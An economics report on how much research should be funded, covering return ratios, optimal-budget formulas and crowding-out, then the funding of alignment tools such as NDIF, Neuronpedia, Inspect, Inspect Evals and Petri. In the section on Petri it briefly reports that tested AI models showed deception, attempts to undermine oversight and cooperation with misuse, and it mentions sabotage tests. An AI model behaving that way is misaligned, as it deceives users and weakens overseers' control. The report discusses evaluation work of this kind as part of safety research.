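NIST (2000) claimed that the returns on its infratechnologies "consistently match or exceed" those on private investment in technology. However, it compared the social returns on projects it had picked for their apparent success with the private returns of companies. This comparison does not show that measurement standards are a better use of public money than other research.

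Beagrie and Houghton compared the biological databases with other information services. Earlier studies had found benefit-cost ratios of about 3 to 6 for libraries and 5.3 for free access to Australian official statistics. The databases did better on every measure, but they cautioned that such comparisons are valid only if the studies use the same methods. The comparison also doesn't include ordinary research projects.

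The ratio of 11 for what database users would pay, the median of 8.5 for NIST's projects and the 2 to 3 for XSEDE are all below the $13.30 per dollar that Jones and Summers calculated for American research as a whole. The Jones and Summers figure includes almost every later effect on the economy, while the others include only a few direct benefits, so it would be misleading to conclude that tools are worth less than other research, just as it would be to conclude from NIST's ratio of 113 that they are worth more.

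A fair comparison would follow grants for tools and for ordinary projects from the same funder and years, include the failures, and value the results of both in the same way. None of these valuations does this. Furman and Stern's comparison of cost per citation comes closer, but it does not put a value on the research.

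## How does a return ratio translate into an amount of underfunding?

Among listed American firms, the social return on research is about four times the private return. The right level of research spending could still be much more or much less than four times the current level, depending on how quickly the benefit of another dollar falls as spending rises and on how much governments and foundations already pay.

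### From a benefit to a budget

Let k be the social benefit of the next dollar at present spending, stated as a present value. If k is above 1, more research is worthwhile, and by Arrow's rule spending should grow until the next dollar brings exactly one dollar. A simple way to describe the fall in the benefit is to assume that it is proportional to spending to the power −η (eta). If S is spending, S₀ its present level and S* the best level, then:

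benefit of the next dollar = k × (S/S₀)^(−η)

at the best level, k × (S*/S₀)^(−η) = 1

therefore S*/S₀ = k^(1/η)

Doubling the budget lowers the benefit of the next dollar by 29 percent if η is 0.5, by 50 percent if η is 1, and by 75 percent if η is 2. The table gives the best level of spending as a multiple of current spending.

| Benefit of the next dollar (k) | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
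| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

When k is 4, the best budget is 16, 4 or 2 times the present one, depending on η. The multiple equals k only when η is 1.

The studies of returns provide little evidence about η, because they estimate the benefit of research near the amount that firms or governments actually spent. Some of them implicitly assume a value. In the formula used by Lucking and colleagues, a given percentage rise in research always raises output by the same percentage. If all firms doubled their R&D stocks, output would rise by about 19 percent and the social return would fall by about 41 percent. That corresponds to an η of 0.75, which would make the best budget 6.3 times the present one when k is 4. But this value of η follows from the equation Lucking and colleagues chose, which they did not test on an economy that had multiplied its research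 budget.

η may be far higher for a single research tool than for research as a whole. For example, the first database of protein structures can be worth many times its cost, but a second copy is worth almost nothing.

### When others already pay

A ratio of 4 between social and private returns means k is 4 only if private investors alone set spending. They stop spending when the next dollar brings them one dollar, and at that point it brings society four dollars, provided both kinds of benefit arrive at the same times. If the government refunds 20 cents of every dollar through a tax credit, firms continue until the next dollar earns them 80 cents, so k is 4 × 0.8, or 3.2. American firms receive such credits, which is one reason to expect k to be lower than the measured ratio.

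Grants can lower k much further. Suppose η is 1 and private investors alone would spend 100, at which point k would be 4. If governments and foundations have raised the total to 267, the next dollar brings 4 × 100/267, or $1.50, in benefits, so the best level is 1.5 times the present one, or 400. Going from 267 to 400 would cost 133 and bring benefits of about 162. Multiplying the present total by the original ratio of 4 would instead raise it to 1,067, at a cost of 800, and bring additional benefits of only about 555.

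The ratio of social to private returns can stay at 4 throughout this example. When total spending reaches 400, the next dollar brings society one dollar and a private investor 25 cents, so a gap between the two returns remains even when funding is exactly right. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, describes a current consensus that social returns exceed private ones even with existing US government support, but that alone does not show that the support is too small.

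For nondefense government research, however, the next dollar still seems to return more than a dollar. If it returns $6.70 to $10, as the estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens implies, an η of 1 would justify a budget 7 to 10 times as large. But a budget that large would be far outside the range of spending on which the estimate is based.

### Jones and Williams's estimate

The best-known calculation of how much research a country should do is in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Charles Jones and John Williams, 1998). It compares the social return on research with the return on ordinary investment, and doesn't use the private return. Because it uses the social return at actual spending levels, its answer already accounts for existing patents and subsidies.

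They defined the social return through a thought experiment. A country moves one unit of output from consumption to research this year. Next year it cuts research by just enough to bring its stock of knowledge back to the path it would otherwise have followed, and it consumes everything it has gained. The gain has three parts:

- The new knowledge raises output for a year.
- It makes other research easier or harder, depending on whether past discoveries help researchers or use up the easy ideas.
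- The cost of producing an idea changes from one year to the next, so knowledge the country already has becomes more or less expensive to replace.

Most statistical studies of industries measure only the first part. Their estimates are still useful because Jones and Williams showed that the other two parts nearly cancel. If past discoveries make new ideas easier to find, they help later research, but they also lower the replacement value of existing knowledge by the same amount. In their model, the remainder is between zero and the growth rate of the economy, so the usual estimates are slightly too low.

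An earlier version, Jones and Williams's *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1997), gives the formula for the best level of research:

best research share ÷ actual research share = ρ ÷ (r − (1 − λ)g)

Both shares are fractions of national output. ρ (rho) is the return estimated in the statistical studies, r is the real return on other investment, and g is the growth rate of output. λ (lambda) measures duplication, like σ in the growth formula of Jones and Summers. If λ is 1, doubling the research done at one time produces twice as many ideas, and if it is 0.5, only 1.4 times as many.

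Jones and Williams put ρ at 28 to 30 percent and r at 7 percent, the average real return on the American stock market over a century. Without the λ term, the ratio is 28/7, so the best share is about 4 times the actual share. In the published version, they state the result as "at least two to four times" actual investment.

They call this estimate conservative for two reasons. First, the 28 percent averages estimates that count only the benefits to the industry that did the research. When three of the studies added the benefits to industries that bought its products, the returns were 71 to 107 percent, which would make the best share 10 to 15 times the actual one. Second, leaving out the λ term lowers the multiple. With a λ of 0.5 and growth of 3.3 percent a year, a 28 percent return gives a multiple of 5.2 instead of 4.

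The calculation uses the formula with k and η. A benefit of 28 cents a year forever is worth $4 when discounted at 7 percent, so k is 4. In their model, η is 1 if we measure spending as a share of output, because the long-run growth rate does not depend on how much research a country does. A country that permanently doubles its research share gets a higher level of income, but its growth rate eventually returns to what it was. It then spends twice the share of output for the same growth, so the return on each dollar is half as large. Lucking and colleagues derive the same relationship and note that it fits their finding of a stable social return, since the American research share was also roughly stable. Because the share changed so little, their data cannot show what would happen to the return if the share quadrupled.

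The multiple of 4 is less conservative than it looks if the estimated returns are too high. Frontier Economics' correction for publication bias lowered the mean return in industry studies to 12 percent, and 12/7 gives a multiple of 1.7. The multiple of 4 also depends on the 28 percent return lasting. If knowledge lost 15 percent of its value each year, a return that starts at 28 cents a year would be worth $1.27 instead of $4, and the best share would be 1.27 times the actual one. Jones and Williams assumed no such loss, an assumption that is more plausible for society than for a single firm. They also limited their claim to applied research by profit-seeking firms, so their multiple is not an estimate for basic science.

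In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (1999), Jones and Williams later checked the result with a different method. They modeled an economy without taxes or subsidies and compared the amount of research firms would choose with the best amount. Spillovers to buyers and later researchers push firms toward too little research, while duplication and business stealing push them toward too much. The table shows their main example, with a real return of 7 percent on other investment.

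| λ | Research share chosen by firms | Best share | Best share ÷ firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 6.6% | 11.1% | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 6.6% | 14.4% | 2.17 |
| 1.00 | 6.6% | 17.0% | 2.55 |

The largest source of underfunding is the gain to buyers that innovators don't capture. If innovators could capture all of it, firms would raise their research share by 140 percent, compared with 16 to 36 percent if innovators could charge later researchers for what they learn from earlier work. Duplication is the main force in the other direction, so the answer depends heavily on λ.

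Jones and Williams argue that λ is at least about 0.5. They calculate this from a return of 30 percent, a research share of 2.2 percent and productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year (0.30 × 0.022/0.0125 = 0.53), so the check depends partly on the return estimates. With a return of 12 percent, the same calculation gives a λ of 0.21, at which firms in the model do slightly too much research.

But firms in the model also do far more research than real ones. Their research share is 6.6 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for American industry, or 3.1 percent including government-funded research. At a λ of 0.5, the best share is 3.6 times that 3.1 percent, rather than 1.67 times the share in the model. Jones and Williams suggest that some of the difference may be research that official statistics miss.

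### Who does the additional research?

A larger budget produces more research only if somebody is available to do it. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most R&D spending pays salaries and that the number of scientists responds little to pay. He found that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defense. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), his data covered 1968 to 1994, and civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, saw no such gains. This makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation for the result.

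Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. A made-up example shows how an error of that size can arise. A country has 100 scientists who earn 100 each, and funders want to hire 10 more. The funders have to raise pay by 4 percent to attract them, and the existing scientists get the raise too. The wage bill rises from 10,000 to 11,440, or 14.4 percent, but the amount of research grows by only 10 percent. Anyone who measures research by spending therefore overstates its growth by 44 percent.

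If pay continued to rise by 4 percent for every 10 percent more scientists, a budget four times as large would buy only about 2.7 times as much research. The extra pay goes to scientists, so it is not lost to society. Suppose k is 4 at present pay and η, applied here to the amount of research, is 1. If we count the scientists' gain in full, the best budget is still 4 times the present one. For a funder that cares only about the research, the best budget is about 2.8 times the present one.

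Van Reenen explains that studies comparing subsidized with unsubsidized firms can miss this effect because both pay the higher wages. He also notes that the supply of researchers is not fixed, particularly where they can immigrate. The number of researchers per thousand workers rose from 5.3 in 1981 to 9.2 in 2017 in the United States, and from 6.3 to 15.3 in less than two decades in South Korea. Higher wages therefore limit a sudden increase in research more than a gradual one. Accordingly, Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, favor tax credits and direct funding in the short run, but think training or admitting more skilled people is likely to do more in the long run.

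### Does public money displace private money?

Higher wages also raise costs for firms that receive no public money, and Goolsbee argued that government funding directly displaces some of their research in this way. Displacement can happen even if wages stay the same. Investors who would spend 100 on their own will spend only 40 if a government pays for 60 of the same research, because the next dollar would then be unprofitable. Total spending stays at 100 until the government itself spends more than that. The government could avoid this by paying a share of each dollar investors spend. If it paid 75 cents, investors would continue until the next dollar earned them 25 cents, which with an η of 1 happens at a total of 400.

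Public money can also attract private money. It may pay for a laboratory that a firm uses for its own projects, produce findings that other firms want to develop, or help a firm that cannot borrow. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested which effect is larger, using data on 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may favor growing industries or struggling ones, so a simple correlation could mislead. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in national defense research spending, which mostly follow wars and elections, and assigned them to industries in fixed proportions. Aerospace, for example, always depends on defense money much more than textiles does.

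They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research in an industry led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. In the American aerospace industry, about $3.0 billion of defense research in 2002 led to an estimated $1.9 billion of additional private research, or 64 cents per public dollar. Defense purchases and military pay showed no similar relationship with private research, which suggests that firms were responding to the research money rather than preparing for larger weapons orders.

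This result is hard to reconcile with complete displacement through wages. An early summary of the study, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, attributes the increase to more research jobs and not just higher labor costs. One industry could still have hired its scientists from another, but the estimate hardly changed when Moretti and colleagues used only differences between countries over time, not between industries. Goolsbee may still be right that part of the money goes into pay, since private research can grow by less than the spending on it.

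The finding applies to public money that firms receive for research. Moretti and colleagues found no significant effect of public money for universities and government laboratories on firms' research, and they describe earlier studies of displacement as mixed. More private spending also need not lead to more discoveries. Fornaro's review of recent studies, *The impact of R&D policies*, finds strong evidence that public support stimulates private research, but the effects on innovation and productivity are less certain.

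The response of private funders affects how much the government must spend more than it affects the best total amount of research. To raise research from 100 to 130, a government must spend 60 if each public dollar displaces 50 cents of private money, 30 if private funders do not react, and about 18 if each public dollar attracts another 64 cents, as in aerospace. The additional research uses the same scientists and equipment in all three cases, so attracting private money reduces the cost to the government but not to society.

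## Who pays for alignment infrastructure, and who benefits?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. Some researchers examine what happens inside a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system. Others test how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives its users. Both groups share libraries for inspecting a model's internal workings, frameworks for running tests, collections of ready-made tests, released models and their analyzed components, and access to computing power. Governments, AI companies and philanthropists pay for parts of this alignment infrastructure.

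### Access to large models

Companies usually keep the parameters of their most advanced models (the numbers set during training) secret, so outsiders can see a model's answers but not the steps that lead to them. Other companies let anyone download their models' parameters, but studying a large model still takes expensive equipment. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 terabyte of memory. That would fill 13 of the 80-gigabyte processors that well-equipped laboratories use.

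Their group at Northeastern University makes two tools for this work. NNsight is a free library that lets a researcher read or change a model's internal activity while it runs. In one example, three lines of code switch on three of a model's artificial neurons, and its output changes from "truth" to "lie." The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a computing service that keeps large models loaded and runs NNsight experiments for people who lack the equipment.

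On an ordinary supercomputer, each team reserves its own processors and loads its own copy of the model, whereas NDIF runs several teams' experiments on one copy. Ten teams that each loaded the 530-billion-parameter model would tie up 130 processors. A shared copy occupies 13, though the teams may have to wait for each other. An additional NNsight user costs Northeastern almost nothing, but an additional NDIF user takes up computing time, which Northeastern could refuse to anyone who doesn't pay.

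Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internal workings of models to find out whether researchers lacked access. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 percent. Much better models were available to download by then, so the survey suggests that equipment and engineering were part of what held researchers back. But some researchers may prefer small models because they are easier to understand, and small models have improved since 2024.

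The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for NDIF through a grant it announced as $9 million. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, shows that the project runs from May 2024 to April 2028 and that NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025. The full cost is probably higher than the grant, because NDIF gets its computing capacity from a center at the University of Illinois. The project's website lists three software engineers. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, separately recommended $1,095,017 over two years for research by NDIF's director, David Bau. Open Philanthropy (2024) describes this as support for his work on interpreting language models, not for the tools.

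By April 2026, NDIF listed 32 papers that had used its resources. Researchers are therefore using the service, but some might have done similar studies on smaller models without it.

### A public catalog of model components

A model's internal activity is long lists of numbers that mean little individually. Researchers often train a second program, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate these numbers into "features," only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might be active whenever a text mentions cats. Training a sparse autoencoder takes computing power, but once someone releases it, anyone can reuse it.

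Neuronpedia is a free website where researchers can look up a model's features, see which texts activate them, and strengthen or weaken them to see how the model's answers change. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023 with data and code from OpenAI. Researchers can now search more than 50 million features and similar components on the site, which also hosts releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba. The site lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, Anthropic and others as supporters, but doesn't give amounts.

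A company that releases components does not necessarily pay for everything that makes them usable. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. To put them on Neuronpedia, somebody had to compute a page of examples for each feature. Lin's group, Decode Research, had finished about 20 percent of these pages when it applied for a grant to complete the rest on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. A donor who had suggested the application expected to provide at least part of the money.

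Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, explained why he later released the site's own code. Each time his team worked with outside researchers, it added functions that everyone could use, but its engineering time limited how often it could do this. He paused most major changes for two months to prepare the code for release, so that researchers could add what they needed themselves. He thought the biggest risk was that poor documentation would keep people from using the code. Documentation is the kind of work that David had expected research to undersupply.

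Decode Research also depends on very few people. A donor who fully funded another of its Manifund requests was sorry that the group's main member with a research background had decided to leave.

### Inspect and the upkeep of its tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a testing framework called Inspect in May 2024. Researchers can use it to set up multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the results and keep a record of each run. The institute's chair at the time, Ian Hogarth, told UKAuthority that collaborating on safety tests required "a shared, accessible approach," and that he hoped other institutes and universities would build on Inspect.

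Other organizations have built on Inspect, UK AISI's framework for evaluating AI models. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, runs its evaluations on a platform built on Inspect. British taxpayers paid for a tool that foreign organizations use for free, much as other countries benefit from American public research.

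UK AISI chose these examples, and it describes two years of work on its testing software but does not say how much that work cost. Adding up the engineering months saved at each organization could also overstate the benefit, as it could when valuing open-source software.

The records are better for Inspect Evals, a library of tests that run on Inspect. UK AISI, Canada's Vector Institute and the London nonprofit Arcadia Impact launched it in November 2024. It had more than 90 tests by September 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026. Most began as code that researchers wrote for a single paper.

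Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe the work of keeping such tests usable. Before accepting a test, they run part of it on leading models and compare the scores with the published ones. They investigate differences of more than 5 percent, which are fairly common because authors often leave out details such as the model's exact settings. Checking every question can be expensive, so contributors often run only 10 to 20 percent of them or spend at most $100, and may miss rare errors. Someone has to repeat the manual checks whenever a test changes. Changes elsewhere can also break tests, and some stopped working when the company Hugging Face released a new version of its software.

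UK AISI paid for the development and upkeep, and Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteers. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a funding request from the autumn of 2025, puts the value of Arcadia's work since January at about £110,000. For September to November, Arcadia expected £53,000 from UK AISI. It had asked the institute to raise its capacity from 1.5 to 3 full-time workers, but budget limits and a new tax requirement cut it to 1.2. Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most bug reports and code submissions within a few days, and it expected to have fewer than 45. (It doesn't name the period, but 1.2 full-time workers supply about 45 hours a week.)

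Poor maintenance takes up users' time. Staff at UK AISI and at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, sent Arcadia detailed feedback. Users did not fully trust the tests, so they ran their own checks, and several organizations repeated the same work. More maintenance would save some of that time, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

Arcadia asked donors for $50,000 and got it, which brought its budget for the three months to £90,000, or £360,000 a year at the same rate. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a budget that Manifund lets him distribute, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both wrote that a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn thought the library deserved hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. No single donor paid for the whole, as with the ten laboratories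 that could share one tool.

The request also quotes praise from users, but Arcadia had asked them for statements supporting its funding, so their praise is no more neutral than the surveys of database users.

Volunteers reduce the cost of upkeep less than one might expect, because someone has to manage them and review their code. Abbas and colleagues organized them in groups of 5 to 10 engineers, each group with a project manager. A different London nonprofit, Generality Labs, now maintains the library. According to its *Inspect Evals*, it accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, though anyone can still report a problem.

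### Why would a company give a tool away?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a testing tool called Petri in October 2025. One AI model acts as an auditor and draws the model under test into a made-up situation, such as a job in which it discovers wrongdoing. A third model then reads the transcript and scores the behavior. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that 111 starting instructions, tried on 14 advanced models, brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. A second version in January 2026 added 70 scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026).

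Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it had reason to build the tool for itself. It says it shared the tool with others because it wants alignment tools to be open and useful to everyone who develops AI, and because it wants people to regard Petri's results as neutral. In May 2026, it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specializes in AI evaluation, to keep the tool independent of any AI company.

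Neutrality matters economically because a company that tests its own product with secret software will have trouble convincing anyone of the result. If outsiders can run the same test on every company's models, a good score is worth more to the company that earns it. Free release may therefore raise the private return on this kind of tool, whereas Nelson and Arrow assumed that a firm profits from knowledge by keeping others from using it. UK AISI has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, which is the sort of outside use that could make the results credible.

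These are Anthropic's published reasons, and it may have others, such as attracting researchers or spreading the cost of upkeep. Its announcement does not mention who will pay Meridian for the work.

Users of a free tool also help its makers. An engineer at UK AISI, writing in support of Arcadia's request, said that bug reports and suggestions from users of Inspect Evals had helped guide the development of Inspect itself. Lin hoped for similar help when he released Neuronpedia's code. None of this help appears as revenue, so measuring the private return by sales alone would give zero.

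A company can charge for similar tools where customers want to understand or control their own AI products. Goodfire, which studies the inside of models, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic less than a year after its founding, to pay for research and develop its Ember platform with customers. That is more than five times the NSF's grant for NDIF. The investors were buying a share of future profits, though, so the amount is not an estimate of Ember's value to alignment research. Goodfire has also released some of its work for free, including a sparse autoencoder, hosted by Neuronpedia, for a large Llama model.

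Sharing can also do harm. CAISI based its version of a hacking test called Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, so an undetected error there could mislead two governments. Abbas and colleagues warn that shared libraries can spread mistakes in this way and lead everyone to overlook the same dangers. They add that people could use evaluation tools to make AI systems better at harmful tasks. Such losses belong in the social return, but nobody has quantified them for any of these tools.

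### How much money goes to the field?

Funders publish totals for AI safety, a broader field that includes alignment. The available figures cover different periods and kinds of work:

| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project, led by UK AISI | £27 million | Total funding announced by February 2026, when it named its first 60 projects |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Safety research and independent evaluations, since late 2023 |
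| Coefficient Giving | About $336 million | Safety research and governance, since 2014 |

The first figure comes from UK AISI and includes contributions from its partners. The second comes from Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum is an industry body whose founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, paid into the fund along with several philanthropies. The third figure, about $46 million for Coefficient Giving's spending in 2023, is less reliable because it comes from Longterm Wiki and not from the funder.

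Adding these amounts would not give a total for the field. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own staff, and according to the wiki, most safety research happens inside those companies. Anthropic's early work on Petri, for instance, would not appear in any of the three rows.

None of the three totals separates shared tools from other research. Separating them would be hard because many tools begin as part of a research project. For example, the Open Philanthropy grant to Bau pays for research by the same group that makes NNsight, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the money went into the library.

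The costs of individual tools at least give a sense of scale. NDIF's $9 million comes to $2.25 million a year, and Inspect Evals would cost £360,000 a year at the level its maintainers wanted. That annual cost would be about 1.3 percent of the Alignment Project's £27 million, although UK AISI announced the £27 million for research projects and paid for Inspect Evals under a separate contract.

### Which tools depend on outside funders?

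The table sorts the tools by the features that predict the size of the gap. The entries in the middle two columns are judgments based on how each tool works and who made it.

| Tool | Can the maker charge? | Would one user build it alone? | Who pays for upkeep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Hardly, since the code is free to copy | Yes, UK AISI did | UK government, with help from contributors |
| Inspect Evals | Hardly | Probably not the whole library | UK AISI and donors in 2025 |
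| NNsight | Hardly | Perhaps a simpler version | NSF, until 2028 |
| NDIF | Yes, for computing time | Few universities could | NSF, until 2028 |
| Neuronpedia | Yes, for the website, but anyone can run a copy | Probably not | Several philanthropies and Anthropic |
| Petri | Hardly | Yes, Anthropic did | Meridian Labs does the work, funder not stated |
| Ember | Yes | Goodfire builds it to sell | Investors and customers |

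Inspect Evals is the most likely to have a large gap between social and private returns. Each organization needs some of its tests, but hardly anyone needs all 200, and every test can break. Inspect and Petri also have many outside users, but UK AISI needed Inspect and Anthropic needed Petri badly enough to build them anyway, so a grant for the first version of either would mostly have saved its maker money.

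NDIF is harder to classify because it could charge for computing time as commercial services do, but a price high enough to cover its costs might exclude the university researchers for whom the NSF created it. NDIF could charge companies and let universities use it for free, if companies without large computers of their own wanted access.

Who pays for upkeep can also change after the first version is finished. Petri and Inspect Evals have both passed from the organizations that first developed them to nonprofits. Some of the work also remains closely tied to one person, JJ Allaire. He created Inspect and founded Meridian Labs, and PyPI, the main public index of Python software, lists Inspect, Inspect Evals and add-ons for Petri under his account. Other people work on all of these, but a funder that wanted to keep them running would have to consider what happens if he stops. For NDIF, the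 question of who pays next will come up by April 2028, when its NSF award ends.

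## Can the estimates be applied to alignment infrastructure?

A funder deciding whether to renew support for a tool like NDIF might look to the economics of research for guidance. The argument for spending more would run as follows:

1. Research has a social return several times its private return.
2. Research tools have an even larger gap.
3. Alignment infrastructure consists of research tools.
4. Alignment infrastructure is therefore underfunded by at least the same factor.

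Nobody appears to have published all four steps as one argument, or to have estimated the social or private return on any alignment tool. But several authors have made parts of the argument. ARI, an American advocacy group, points to the NIH's effect on biotechnology patents and to the Human Genome Project, and urges Congress to apply "a similar toolkit" to the science of testing AI systems. *From a grants economy to a gifts economy*, a forum post, recommends that donors buy tools for shared use because "a single well-chosen asset serves thousands of users."

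Esposito and Zhang's *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) comes closest to a formal version, with a model of the benchmarks that measure AI systems. The organization that maintains a benchmark captures only a share α of its value to society, so it stops investing when the next dollar would bring society 1/α dollars, or $4 if α is one-quarter. The model allows α to be any number between 0 and 1, so it shows that maintainers invest too little but not by how much.

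Alignment infrastructure consists largely of research tools, but not every research tool has a large gap between social and private returns. And the right budget depends on k, the social benefit of the next dollar, not on the ratio of those returns.

### Funders who do not seek a profit

The ratio of about 4 comes from listed companies, which seek a profit. Governments and philanthropies, which pay for many alignment tools, have other aims. If a foundation counted everyone's benefits and had unlimited money, it would keep spending until the next dollar brought one dollar of benefit, so k would be 1.

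The ratio of social to private returns could still be enormous. If a donor in a country of 300 million people pays for a tool that makes everyone there slightly safer, the donor receives about one 300-millionth of the benefit. That ratio doesn't imply that the country should spend 300 million times as much.

Real foundations have limited money, so k can be above 1 even if they count every benefit. Suppose a foundation divides its budget so that the last dollar brings $5 of benefit in every field it supports, including alignment tools. Society would gain from more spending on alignment tools, but the foundation could not increase the total benefit by moving money to them from its other fields.

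*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which Coefficient Giving published while trying to recruit donors, argues that total funding is still too low. It claims that outside donors can typically find opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner. This figure compares one set of grants with another, so it is not an estimate of k. If the last dollar from Good Ventures produced 50 cents of benefit, a dollar given to those opportunities would produce $1 to $2.50.

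Altruistic researchers may also consider only a small part of the benefit. *Who aligns the alignment researchers*, another forum post, makes the rough assumption that researchers care about 150 other people, each a tenth as much as themselves, which is equivalent to valuing 15 other lives as much as their own. Researchers with only this motive would ignore almost all of the benefit, though a funder that tries to count everyone would not.

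The usual argument that companies invest too little applies more directly to AI companies because they seek a profit, but even they may not all underinvest. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it is not paid for all the benefits. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit.

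### What is a lower risk worth?

The studies of companies and of national growth measure output, so they leave out the prevention of disasters, which may be the main benefit of alignment research. They therefore probably understate the gap between social and private returns, because companies have little reason to prevent losses that fall on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of intimate images made with AI without the consent of the person shown, who suffers losses that the AI company does not.

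A company also cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose an accident would cost society 1,000 and bankrupt the company responsible, which is worth 100. Research that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth 10 to society but only 1 to the company's owners. An insurer that covers several AI companies would have a reason to pay for such research, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists safety research among the ways insurers can reduce losses. But the same paper describes the state as the insurer of last resort for catastrophes, so taxpayers would still bear part of the largest losses.

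Charles Jones of Stanford University, who had estimated the best level of research with Williams, valued the lives at stake instead in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He is not the Jones of Jones and Summers. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. This calculation counts only people alive today.

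In Jones's model, society can spend money to lower the risk that AI kills everyone. His formula for the risk can be written as:

remaining risk = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^z)

δ₀ (delta) is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ (phi) is the share of it that spending could ever remove. Total spending, z, is measured in years of national output. ξ (xi) is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's output would remove. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1 percent and both φ and ξ at one-half, so spending a full year's output would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

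In Jones's model, society spends on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more than the consumption given up. If the danger is ten years away, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
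| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20 percent of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people, as many as are alive today, also count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. By his rule, spending is worthwhile only if ξ × T × WTP is greater than 1, where T is the number of years until the danger arrives and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value, in years of output, of removing all the removable risk. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

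These figures are hard to reconcile. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs 1.58 years of output, but removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years. The model appears to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. If we count all ten years of costs, T drops out of the rule and the baseline gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the optimal amount of spending is zero.

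Large spending is still worthwhile if the risk is higher. With all costs counted, the best level of spending is 8.3 percent of output if the risk is 5 percent, and 15.8 percent if the risk is 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, but he does not say what period their answers covered.

The model also treats the first dollars as scarcely more effective than later ones. Its formula implies that spending $310 million a year for ten years, about 0.001 percent of American output, would lower the risk by only 0.00003 percentage points. If the first few hundred million dollars pay for the best research, they may lower it by much more. They would need to be only two or three times as effective as the formula implies to be worthwhile even at a risk of 1 percent. Jones told Gilson (2026), for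 a Stanford article, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." He may therefore be right even if the best level is far below 8 percent of output.

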